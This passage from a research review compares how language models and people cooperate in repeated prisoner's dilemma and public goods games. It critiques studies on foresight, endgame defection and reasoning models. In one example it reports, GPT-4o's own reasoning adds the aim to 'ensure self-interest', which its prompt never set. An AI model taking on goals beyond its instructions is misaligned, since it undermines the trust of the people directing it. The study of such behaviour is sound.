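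The reported payoffs are also too high for the reported cooperation rates. A player earns at most 3 points in a round when cooperating and at most 5 when defecting. Someone who cooperates in 78.5% of rounds can therefore average no more than 3.43 points, even with a partner who never defects, yet the paper reports 4.12. Four of the five reported payoffs are well above the limit. The fifth exceeds it by an amount small enough to be rounding, but would still require a partner who cooperated in every round.

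The two columns may cover different rounds. According to the caption, the cooperation rate is for play after the switch, while the payoffs might be averages over the whole game. That would remove the contradiction, but people would have had to defect in at least 56% of all rounds to average 4.12 points, and the model in at least 62% to average 4.25. The cooperation rates in the table would then be poor evidence of how either of them usually played.

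The paper is also inconsistent about whether models or people adapt faster. The abstract says that models rival or surpass people, and the table supports this. But the introduction lists the finding that models adapt more slowly as one of the paper's contributions. Until Singh and colleagues resolve these contradictions, their study can't be counted as evidence that models are more exploitative than people, and with ten participants it would be weak evidence in any case.

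### Early signs of the opposite

Other studies from the same period found that models cooperate more than people do. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5 play a single-round prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another who has no say. They compared its choices with those of people in laboratory experiments and found that it tended more strongly towards fairness in the dictator game. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, summarise the study as showing that the model leaned further towards both fairness and cooperation than people did. They also cite a 2024 study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, which found that chatbots cooperated more often than people.

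Cooperation in single-round games is evidence against the idea that models always choose the highest immediate payoff, but it doesn't show that they can plan.

Fontana and colleagues used much longer games. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, from 0 to 1, and repeated each game 100 times. They first quizzed the models on the rules, past moves and the running score, and adjusted the prompt until most answers were right. Such checks were rare at the time. When Llama 2 could see the full history of a game against a permanent defector, it began defecting within five to ten rounds, but gradually returned to cooperating, and did so fully after round 50. When it could see only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting, so the researchers used the shorter history from then on.

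The three models played quite differently:

- Llama 2 hardly cooperated at all when its opponent cooperated less than 40% of the time. Its cooperation then rose steeply, with the turning point at an opponent who cooperated in 60% to 70% of rounds.
- GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with mostly hostile opponents, but never reached full cooperation, even with an opponent that always cooperated.
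- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with every opponent that ever defected, and in nearly all rounds with the one that never did.

Fontana and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, and that Llama 3 was closer to the human level. This comparison is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The study had no human participants, so the researchers relied on published experiments in which people played other people. They also treated a hostile opponent as equivalent to payoffs that discourage cooperation. In the published experiments, people facing such payoffs mostly chose permanent defection, whereas the models' play against hostile opponents looked more like grim trigger. But against an opponent that cooperates half the time, grim trigger turns into permanent defection after only two rounds on average, so the two strategies are the same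 for the other 98 rounds.

A random opponent is also a poor test of foresight, because the best reply is always to defect, however far ahead a player looks. Llama 3 came closest to doing this, and the paper calls its play exploitative. It would be just as fair to say that Llama 3 was the only one of the three models to play close to the best strategy against these opponents. The exception was when the opponent always cooperated, where Llama 3 gave up the gain from defecting.

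All three models are now several generations old. They are mainly of historical interest here, showing that even in 2024, models given the same prompt and opponents could play generously or ruthlessly.

### Small open models beside people

In October 2026, Gao and Raffo tested five small models that anyone can download and run: Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied the 100-round experiment of Montero-Porras and colleagues, using the same payoffs and calling the moves blue and yellow. In the prompt, they told each model that it was a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, and that its only goal was to maximise its total points.

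Four of the five models cooperated more than people in both conditions. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Qwen cooperated in all 100 rounds, whether its partner stayed the same or changed. Gemma cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones, and Falcon was above 87% in both. With a fixed partner, Llama was closer to the human rate and ended the game near it, but was well above it for most of the earlier rounds.

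The gap between these models' cooperation and people's is largest when partners change, which is also where it is hardest to explain as foresight. The model knew that its opponent would change, and the opponent kept no memory of earlier rounds, so cooperating could not earn a reward from the same player later. People cooperated half as much when partners changed, but three of these models kept cooperating at nearly the same rate, which suggests a general inclination to cooperate. This is evidence against the claim that models take the immediate gain, but it doesn't show that these models value the future more than people do.

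Phi is the exception, cooperating with a fixed partner in 28.0% of rounds, half the human rate. It earned 177 points, compared with an average of 212 for people and 300 for Qwen. As the claim predicts, Phi gave up a profitable relationship and earned less as a result. With changing partners, however, its cooperation rose to 50.0%, well above the human rate of 28.5%. Gao and Raffo describe Phi's rate with a fixed partner as relatively close to that of people, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 28 percentage points.

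These numbers are limited evidence because each model appears to have played a single 100-round game in each condition, while the human averages come from more than 90 people. Qwen scored 300 points, the total for 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, so its partner never defected and the game didn't test whether Qwen would retaliate. The models are also small and were far from the best available in 2026. Still, the gap for Qwen, Gemma and Falcon is so large that repeating the games is unlikely to reverse it.

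### The same game, opposite results

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* provides the strongest evidence that the answer differs between models. It repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six models from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives cooperation rates in games of exactly four rounds and in games with a 75% chance of continuing after each round, which also last four rounds on average.

| Player | Known four rounds | δ = 0.75 |
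|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 14% |
| o1 | 3% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 1% |

The paper's six models had a pooled cooperation rate of 37.8% at δ = 0.75, almost the same as the human rate of 37.6%. Individually, only GPT-4o was close to the human rate. The two Claude models cooperated far more than people did, and DeepSeek-V3, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated far less.

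The claim that models take the immediate gain fits o1 and DeepSeek-R1 well. They almost always defected, although the payoffs allow cooperation to be sustained at δ = 0.75. We can't tell from the rates alone whether this reflects short-sightedness or distrust. Both are reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer, but the researchers also ran Claude 3.7 as a reasoning model, and it cooperated in two-thirds of rounds.

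The human figures combine results from two payoff tables, but the models played only the less favourable one. People probably cooperated less under that table than the combined figures show. If so, comparing results from that table alone would bring DeepSeek-V3 closer to people and move the Claude models further away. The gap for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 would remain unless people had almost stopped cooperating.

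### When people play against the model

The most recent comparison, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), reports laboratory sessions held between March and June 2026 with 234 students at two British universities. Most of them played seven games for money against GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2025, and they knew that it was a chatbot. Exploiting a cooperator paid 37, mutual cooperation 30, mutual defection 17 and being exploited 0. Players had a strong incentive to keep cooperating, because δ was 0.8, far above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.35.

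In games where participants could not exchange messages with their partner, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation at least 98% of the time, while people did so between 50% and 65% of the time. Cooperation broke down in 64% of these games, and the person defected first in 99.6% of those breakdowns. Going by the number of games played, GPT-5.2 defected first in about one game out of nearly 400. From the strategies that best fitted each side's moves, the researchers estimated that 40% of the people always defected and that GPT-5.2 never used that strategy.

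People might have cooperated more with a human partner. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier research in which people expected a machine to be as cooperative as a person but still exploited it more, and felt less guilt. Their own experiment had no pairs of people who played without messages, so it can't show how much people defected because their partner was a machine. It's fairer to compare the model with the human pairs who could chat before every round. These people cooperated in the first round of about 83% of games, while GPT-5.2, with the same opportunity to chat, did so in at least 96%.

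Without messages, GPT-5.2 punished a defection for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60% of cases it kept defecting until the game ended. People usually punished for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds, and often not at all. Anwar and Georgalos see this as consistent with the unforgiving play that Akata and colleagues described in GPT-4. But tit-for-tat accounts for an estimated 90% of GPT-5.2's play in these games, and grim trigger for only 8%. A tit-for-tat player defects for as long as its partner does, and many of these partners kept defecting. Much of the long punishment was therefore probably a response to people who never cooperated again, rather than a refusal to forgive those who did.

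In the direct comparisons, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 chased immediate payoffs more than people did. So did DeepSeek-V3 when the length of the game was uncertain, and Phi when it had a fixed partner. Claude 3.5 and 3.7, GPT-5.2 and most of the small open models chased them less than people did. GPT-4 is the model most often cited as evidence that models chase immediate payoffs more, but none of these studies gave it the same test as people, and its record against cooperative partners suggests that it would not have defected first. Release dates don't explain the differences between models. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 came out within weeks of each other in early 2025, but in the same game Claude 3.7 cooperated in 66% of rounds and DeepSeek-R1 in 1%.

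## Do models respond to how long the game will last?

Some models respond to how long the game will last, but many respond only to whether another round is possible, not to how likely one is. Changing the length of the game while keeping the payoffs fixed tests foresight more directly than comparing cooperation rates, as this report has done so far.

### The strategies of five models

Pal and colleagues questioned five models, and the table shows how many times out of 50 each one cooperated. They told the models only that the interaction would last "several rounds".

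| Model | Round one | Both cooperated | Partner exploited the model | Model exploited the partner | Both defected | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
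| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

After mutual cooperation, all five models cooperated every time. A short-sighted player would have defected to earn 5 points instead of 3, so none of them was short-sighted under this prompt. They differed mainly in what they did after cooperation broke down. GPT-4o never cooperated again, while Claude resumed cooperating after a single round of retaliation.

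These strategies depend partly on how much of the game's history the prompt includes. When the prompt described the last two rounds, Claude defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. Its one-round strategy can't take that earlier exploitation into account because it depends only on the last round.

The researchers also described a single game with no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected all 50 times, and Gemini defected 42 times. These four models evidently cooperate in the repeated game because it is repeated. Llama cooperated all 50 times, so its cooperation in the repeated game isn't evidence of foresight.

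### Changing the odds of another round

Pal and colleagues then replaced "several rounds" with a stated chance that the game would end after each round. They tested four values, from 1% (δ = 0.99) to 50% (δ = 0.5), and Claude gave identical answers at all four.

Llama's answers also barely changed between the four values, but they differed from its answers to the "several rounds" prompt. When the prompt mentioned that the game could end, even with a 1% chance, Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger.

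GPT-4 reacted even more strongly in the experiments of Akata and colleagues. According to Pal and colleagues, it defected in every round when the prompt gave a probability of the game ending, however small. A short-sighted player would do the same, but GPT-4 had not played this way in its ten-round games with cooperative partners. Its successor, GPT-4o, continued to open with cooperation and to cooperate after mutual cooperation at all four values.

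Gemini and GPT-5 did respond to the odds. The paper's supplement reports Gemini's results twice, and the table gives a range where the two sets of numbers differ.

| Cooperation rate | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, round one | 98% | 74–90% | 50–60% | 20–46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after mutual defection | 42–48% | 34–64% | 20–28% | 6–12% |
| GPT-5, round one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
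| GPT-5, after exploiting its partner | 86% | 84% | 78% | 18% |
| GPT-5, after mutual defection | 100% | 98% | 100% | 64% |

Gemini became less likely to cooperate in the first round, while GPT-5 became less likely to return to cooperation after it broke down. Gemini's first-round cooperation rates resemble those of experienced human players, whose fitted rates in their fifteenth game are 75% at δ = 0.9 and 43% at δ = 0.5.

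Llama's strategy was an equilibrium at all four values, while the other two models' strategies were not equilibria at any of them. Llama achieved this by giving nearly the same answers every time, so equilibrium play is a poor sign of foresight here.

Claude's strategy, Forgiver, is easiest to exploit in short games. A partner who always defects against it earns 22% more than one who always cooperates when δ, the probability of another round, is 0.5, but only 0.3% more when δ is 0.99.

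### When cooperation stops paying

In a separate series of games, the researchers varied the gain from defecting, x, from 0 to 10 points. The prompt again mentioned only "several rounds". Gemini cooperated in the first round of 46 out of 50 games when x was 1, but only 5 when x was 9. GPT-5 became less forgiving as x rose. Claude used the Forgiver strategy at every value below 10.

At x = 10, mutual defection pays as much as mutual cooperation, so players gain nothing by sustaining cooperation, however long the game lasts. Yet Claude, GPT-4o and Llama opened with cooperation all 50 times, while Gemini did so 14 times and GPT-5 did so 8 times. The first three models' opening cooperation looks more like a habit in repeated games than a calculation about later payoffs.

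Claude's forgiveness did not hurt it in the tournaments that Pal and colleagues ran between the five models' strategies. Its strategy won 12 of 15 tournaments when strategies also played copies of themselves, and 11 of 15 when they did not. But nearly all the strategies would cooperate with a cooperative partner, so Claude's seldom met an opponent that would exploit its forgiveness.

### The last of ten rounds

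The same five models also played ten-round games against each other and against copies of themselves, one game per pairing. When the prompt gave the length as "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated throughout. When it gave the length as exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in every game it played, while the other four models cooperated to the end.

Cooperating in the tenth and final round is a mistake for a player who cares only about points, whatever it believes about its partner. Defecting earns more whichever move the partner makes, and the partner has no later round in which to retaliate.

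Claude and GPT-4o defected every time in the single-round game, so concern for the partner's points is a poor explanation for their cooperation in the last of ten rounds. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and no round follows. People in Dal Bó's experiment treated the two situations much alike. Perhaps the models were reciprocating nine rounds of cooperation, or perhaps they didn't register that round ten was the last. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

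GPT-5 earned 32 points against each of the other models, which each earned 27. In the game between two copies of GPT-5, both defected in round ten and each earned 28. GPT-5 didn't follow backward induction all the way to defecting in round one, but doing that against partners who reciprocate would have earned it fewer points.

### Endgames across 25 models

Newer models handle the last round in very different ways. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, with prompts that stated the number of rounds. In the ten-round games, Affonso found three patterns:

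- **Defecting at the end:** Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and more than 54% of the time through round nine, then not at all in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate also fell to zero in round ten.
- **Cooperating to the end:** Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated at least 99% of the time in round one and still did so 56% to 57% of the time in round ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 59% of the time in round ten.
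- **Defecting throughout:** GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round, and Gemini 2.0 Flash never exceeded 18.5%.

Only the models that defected throughout clearly played as if each round were a separate chance to take the highest payoff. But GPT-5 Nano, one of these models, may have used backward induction, which also leads to defection in every round when the number of rounds is known, as it was here. Testing it in games with an uncertain ending would help show which explanation is right.

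Affonso compares the Gemini models' play to the reputation-building theory of Kreps and colleagues. A simpler explanation is enough, because defecting only in round ten just requires a model to recognise the last round. The finding itself is hard to dispute, since a rate of exactly zero can't result from averaging over different opponents.

The Claude figures are harder to interpret because they combine several kinds of cooperation game and many opponents, including programs that always defect. Across these games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. At these rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in round ten if 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine. Retaliation alone may therefore explain the fall in cooperation from round one, without any adjustment for the end of the game. Affonso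 suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may simply not apply backward induction.

This study's results also contradict those of Pal and colleagues. In Affonso's games, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% of the time after its partner defected. In the earlier study, the same model always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Affonso tested a wider range of games, let models explain their choices and used a setting that makes answers more random. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results, so it would be unwise to generalise about Llama from either study.

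A developer's name is also an unreliable guide to how often a model cooperates. Rates changed greatly between generations of the same developer's models, although Affonso identifies the developer as the best predictor. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

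### The same game described in two ways

The wording used to describe a game's length can affect cooperation more than the length itself, as the full set of cooperation rates from *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* shows. The first three columns are for games of known length, and the last three are for games with a stated chance of another round.

| Player | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
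|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 10% | 21% | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| All six models | 16% | 21% | 24% | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 25% | 31% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 38% | 41% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 38% | 47% | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 25% | 21% | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

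A game with no chance of another round (δ = 0) is a one-round game. People cooperated at about the same rate whichever way the game was described, but Claude 3.5 cooperated 38% of the time when told the game would last one round and 100% of the time when told the chance of another round was zero. For Claude 3.7, the rates were 25% and 63%.

The researchers concluded that models in general are too easily influenced by language about the future. But the two Claude models account for nearly all of the gap between the combined rates of 16% and 33%. The differences for the other four models are small and almost cancel out. Each model appears to have made 32 choices in each single-round condition, so GPT-4o's rise from 22% to 31% amounts to three choices.

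Increasing δ from 0.5 to 0.75 is a better test of foresight, because it crosses the grim-trigger threshold of 0.54 for the models' payoffs. Human cooperation rose by 10 points between these two values. No model's rate rose by more than 1 point, and GPT-4o's fell by 12 and DeepSeek-V3's by 9. Both of these models had cooperated more at δ = 0.5 than at δ = 0, so they may have taken into account that the game could continue, but not that it was now likely to last longer.

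The design could hide a small response to game length. The models played each other, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always defected. Longer games gave the more cooperative models more chances to retaliate, which would lower their cooperation rates even if they started out more willing to cooperate. Reporting first-round choices separately would have avoided this problem.

### Noticing the kind of game but not the number

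Other studies also suggest that models distinguish between kinds of game more readily than between probabilities. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions cooperated more when the game's ending was uncertain than when it was known. The difference was 1.8 to 3.3 tokens, the study's unit of cooperation. Smaller models showed no such difference, and neither did base models of any size, which have not been trained to follow instructions. None of the models defected in the last round.

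According to the paper, this happens because the larger model retrieves a strategy suited to the kind of game but doesn't reason backwards from the end. The paper suggests that the ability to do so may appear only in models larger than those it tested, which would fit Affonso's results for Gemini. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the large Claude models Affonso tested often cooperated in the last round.

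Tewolde and colleagues likewise found that changing δ had little effect on cooperation between models that played repeatedly with the same partner. When models relied on reputation instead, they cooperated more at lower δ, the opposite of what theory predicts.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested models in a donation game, where one player can give up some payoff to benefit another. It varied the discount factor, the weight given to payoffs in the next round, which plays the same role as δ. As expected, most models cooperated more as this factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99, especially those designed for reasoning. This range is much wider than the one Pal and colleagues tested, so some models that seem insensitive between 0.5 and 0.99 might still respond when future payoffs count for very little.

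### Tournaments with almost no future

Payne and Alloui-Cros tested such a case in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They ran seven tournaments, most of which placed two language models among ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases, and after each one, strategies that scored well per move gained a larger share of the population, while unsuccessful ones could die out. The prompt stated the chance of the match ending, told the models to maximise their total score, and asked them to explain each move before making it.

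The table gives cooperation rates in the five tournaments that varied only the model generation and δ.

| Model | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

At δ = 0.25, which is too low to sustain cooperation, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating. Its numbers grew from two of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini was eliminated by the third phase. The researchers ran each tournament only once, but Gemini's drop in cooperation is too large to dismiss as chance. It also can't be mainly a reaction to hostile opponents, because matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average and about three-quarters of the choices were therefore opening moves.

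The researchers say GPT-4o mini became an almost pure cooperator at δ = 0.25. But its cooperation rate may have risen to 96% just because shorter matches gave it fewer chances to retaliate. After an opponent exploited it, it returned to cooperation between 16% and 19% of the time at all three values of δ. It is safer to conclude that it failed to adjust to the shorter matches, which put it at a disadvantage in this population.

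The models wrote 31,949 explanations. Two other language models checked a random tenth of them for references to how long the match might last. Google's models referred to it in 99% of the sampled explanations at δ = 0.25, compared with 55% at δ = 0.75. OpenAI's models did so in three of ten sampled explanations at δ = 0.25, but that sample is too small to establish a rate.

Models also cooperated at different rates when they mentioned the length of the match. At δ = 0.75, Google's models cooperated in 63% of the moves where they mentioned it and 82% of those where they did not. Across all the tournaments, OpenAI's models cooperated in 91% of the moves where they mentioned it and 84% of the rest. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini wrote that there was a 75% chance that the match would end, but that cooperating "could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds".

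In one of the sampled explanations at δ = 0.25, Gemini mentioned the length of the match and still cooperated. It had calculated an average length of four rounds, which would be correct if the chance of ending were 25% instead of 75%, and cooperating is reasonable in a match that long. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the written reasoning shapes the decision. The example is persuasive, but it is only one, and the broader correlations could also arise if models wrote explanations to fit moves they were already inclined to make.

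### An ending the models could not see

Evidence about endgames is only useful if the models know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, they did not know, because the games had a fixed length that the prompt did not mention. The paper's first version wrongly said that the games had a random length of seven to 15 rounds and that players knew the upper limit, which led to a mistaken comparison with backward induction.

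The first version also contained a false endgame effect. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, often used up its limit of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) before answering. The software recorded each missing answer as a defection, and these made up 78% of the model's recorded choices. The researchers had credited Kimi with "strategic defection timing", a claim they have since withdrawn. Cooperation across all models appeared to fall to 76%, mostly because of these missing answers. Without them, it stayed between 89% and 95%.

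In the corrected results, GPT-5 Mini must have cooperated in roughly two-fifths of its rounds or more, compared with 6% in Affonso's study. It made nearly a fifth of the valid choices, so a lower rate would have pulled overall cooperation below 89%, even if every other model always cooperated. This casts doubt on the idea that GPT-5 Mini defects whatever the circumstances. The unknown ending could explain its higher cooperation rate, but so could the messages that players exchanged before each round.

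### Impatience, insensitivity or foresight?

The table gives the description that best fits each model. "Not tested" means that none of these studies provides a usable test.

| Model | As another round becomes less likely | In a known last round | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Forgives less | Defects | Foresight |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost stops cooperating | Not tested | Foresight |
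| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Not tested | Defect | Foresight, at least about the last round |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with cooperation less often | Cooperates | Foresight about the odds, but not the last round |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Still open with cooperation, unless there is no later round | Cooperate | Mostly insensitive |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Hardly change | Not tested | Insensitive to the odds, sensitive to wording |
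| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Not tested | Often cooperate | Probably insensitive to the ending |
| GPT-4o mini | Does not cooperate less | Not tested | Insensitive |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Hardly changes | Cooperates | Insensitive, but inconsistent between studies |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No consistent change | Not tested | Unclear |
| o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | Almost always defect | Not tested | Short-sighted or distrustful |
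| GPT-5 Nano | Not tested | Defects, as in every other round | Short-sighted or using backward induction |

Short-sightedness is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for a few models. A much better test would be to have o1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 Nano play against a partner that they know follows grim trigger, with δ at 0.9. They would have no reason to distrust the partner and no known last round to reason back from, so permanent defection would be strong evidence that they disregard later payoffs.

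None of these studies varied δ for the newest models. Affonso's games with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had a known length, and Anwar and Georgalos tested GPT-5.2 only at δ = 0.8. GPT-5.2 cooperated steadily at that value, as a far-sighted player would, but a model that ignored the chance of another round could have played the same way.

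## Does more reasoning make models less cooperative?

Several reasoning models defect in single-shot games where ordinary chat models cooperate, but most comparisons in repeated games find that reasoning models cooperate about as much as chat models or only slightly less. In a single-shot game, defecting earns more points than cooperating whatever the partner does. In a long game with a partner who reciprocates, defecting early usually earns fewer points overall. A model that simply got better at earning points would therefore cooperate less in single-shot games and more in long ones.

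### Games played once

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers. Only the Claude comparison uses a single model with reasoning switched off and on. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the partner, who receives 200.

They also used a public goods game, in which four players each keep 100 points or put them into a pool that is doubled and split equally. A contributor gets back only 50 points from their own 100, so each player always ends up with more by keeping them, but the group earns the most if everyone contributes.

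The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated when it made a single choice.

| Models (without / with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate fell by about 80 percentage points for OpenAI's models and over 90 for Google's, but only 3 or 4 for the others. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated to begin with, while Claude still cooperated nearly always when it used reasoning. In the dictator game, though, Claude's average gift fell from 41 to 32 points out of 100 with reasoning.

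Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game. Cooperation fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and was 33% with 15. In one example, the model's last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", an aim that was not in the prompt. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect, although that request may have suggested that the first answer was wrong.

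Three more games tested whether models would give up points to punish selfish behaviour. In one, the model saw a player take points from someone else and could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its counterpart, but the results for DeepSeek and Claude depended on the game. Punishing a stranger earns nothing if the game ends there, so o1's lower rate of punishment, like its defections, is consistent with favouring its own score.

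These games were single-shot, but the prompts described "future interaction" as uncertain, which could be a reason to cooperate. When Pal and colleagues ruled out further interaction, GPT-4o defected all 50 times without writing any reasoning. Their payoffs and wording were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but GPT-4o's cooperation may depend on the possibility of future interaction. Reasoning may also matter less for newer models, since Tewolde and colleagues found that recent ones consistently defect in single-shot games with or without it.

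### Groups that lose by free-riding

Li and Shirado then had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game, using every mix of GPT-4o and o1. They did not tell the models in advance that the game would repeat. After each round, they showed the models the results and told them that they would play again with the same group.

All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups, which cooperated about 20% of the time. Each additional o1 in a group lowered its total. These totals must be gains on top of the 4,000 points that four players would have kept by never contributing. With those points included, the GPT-4o groups finished with about 1.7 times as much as the o1 groups, rather than 5.3 times.

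In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o responded by contributing less over time, while o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation ended below 50%, although GPT-4o had started at 95%.

The experiment shows that a group of o1 players does badly, but it doesn't show that any one of them made a mistake. While three players keep contributing, the fourth gains 150 points a round by free-riding and 100 by contributing. Free-riding therefore leaves o1 with fewer points only if the others cut back enough in response. The researchers could test this by replacing the only o1 player in a group of contributors with a player that always contributes, and comparing what each earns.

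Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found more free-riding by reasoning models in a longer public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Before contributing, each player chose between a group with no sanctions and one where members could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three. In the table, a free-rider is a player that contributed five tokens or fewer in a given round.

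| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

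For comparison, people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens in the 2006 experiment that inspired this one. Each player earns 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes.

Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one, but o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, which complicates the paper's conclusion. Its three versions are the only test here of the same model reasoning more or less. The high-effort result comes from a single run, as does o1-preview's, so the increase needs to be replicated. o3-mini didn't earn more at high effort, because it punished heavily. At its average contribution, it would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round without any punishment, instead of 37.

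This game is repeated, but players had little chance to reciprocate directly because the researchers shuffled their labels every round. Contributing might influence the group, but it could not build a relationship with a particular player. In a group of seven, each token contributed returned 0.23 tokens to the contributor. In one case, o1-mini generated a correct explanation that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff in the group without sanctions.

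Llama's reasoning was less sound. It wrote that a full contribution would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", which is false unless other players reward the contribution or respond by contributing more. Llama also mentioned possible rewards, so its choice was not necessarily a mistake. But its high contributions are weak evidence that it understood the dilemma and chose to be generous.

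### Twenty rounds with a reciprocating partner

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) is a much better test of early defection. Models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner. In each round, a player earned 7 points for defecting against a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 2 for cooperating with a defector. Against tit-for-tat, a player would earn 64 points by always defecting, 100 by always cooperating and 102 by defecting only in the last round.

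The researchers varied three things about the partner:

- **Reputation:** the prompt described the partner as cooperative or competitive, based on an earlier questionnaire, or gave no information.
- **Strategy:** a generous partner always rewarded cooperation and sometimes forgave defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just enough to encourage cooperation while exploiting it.
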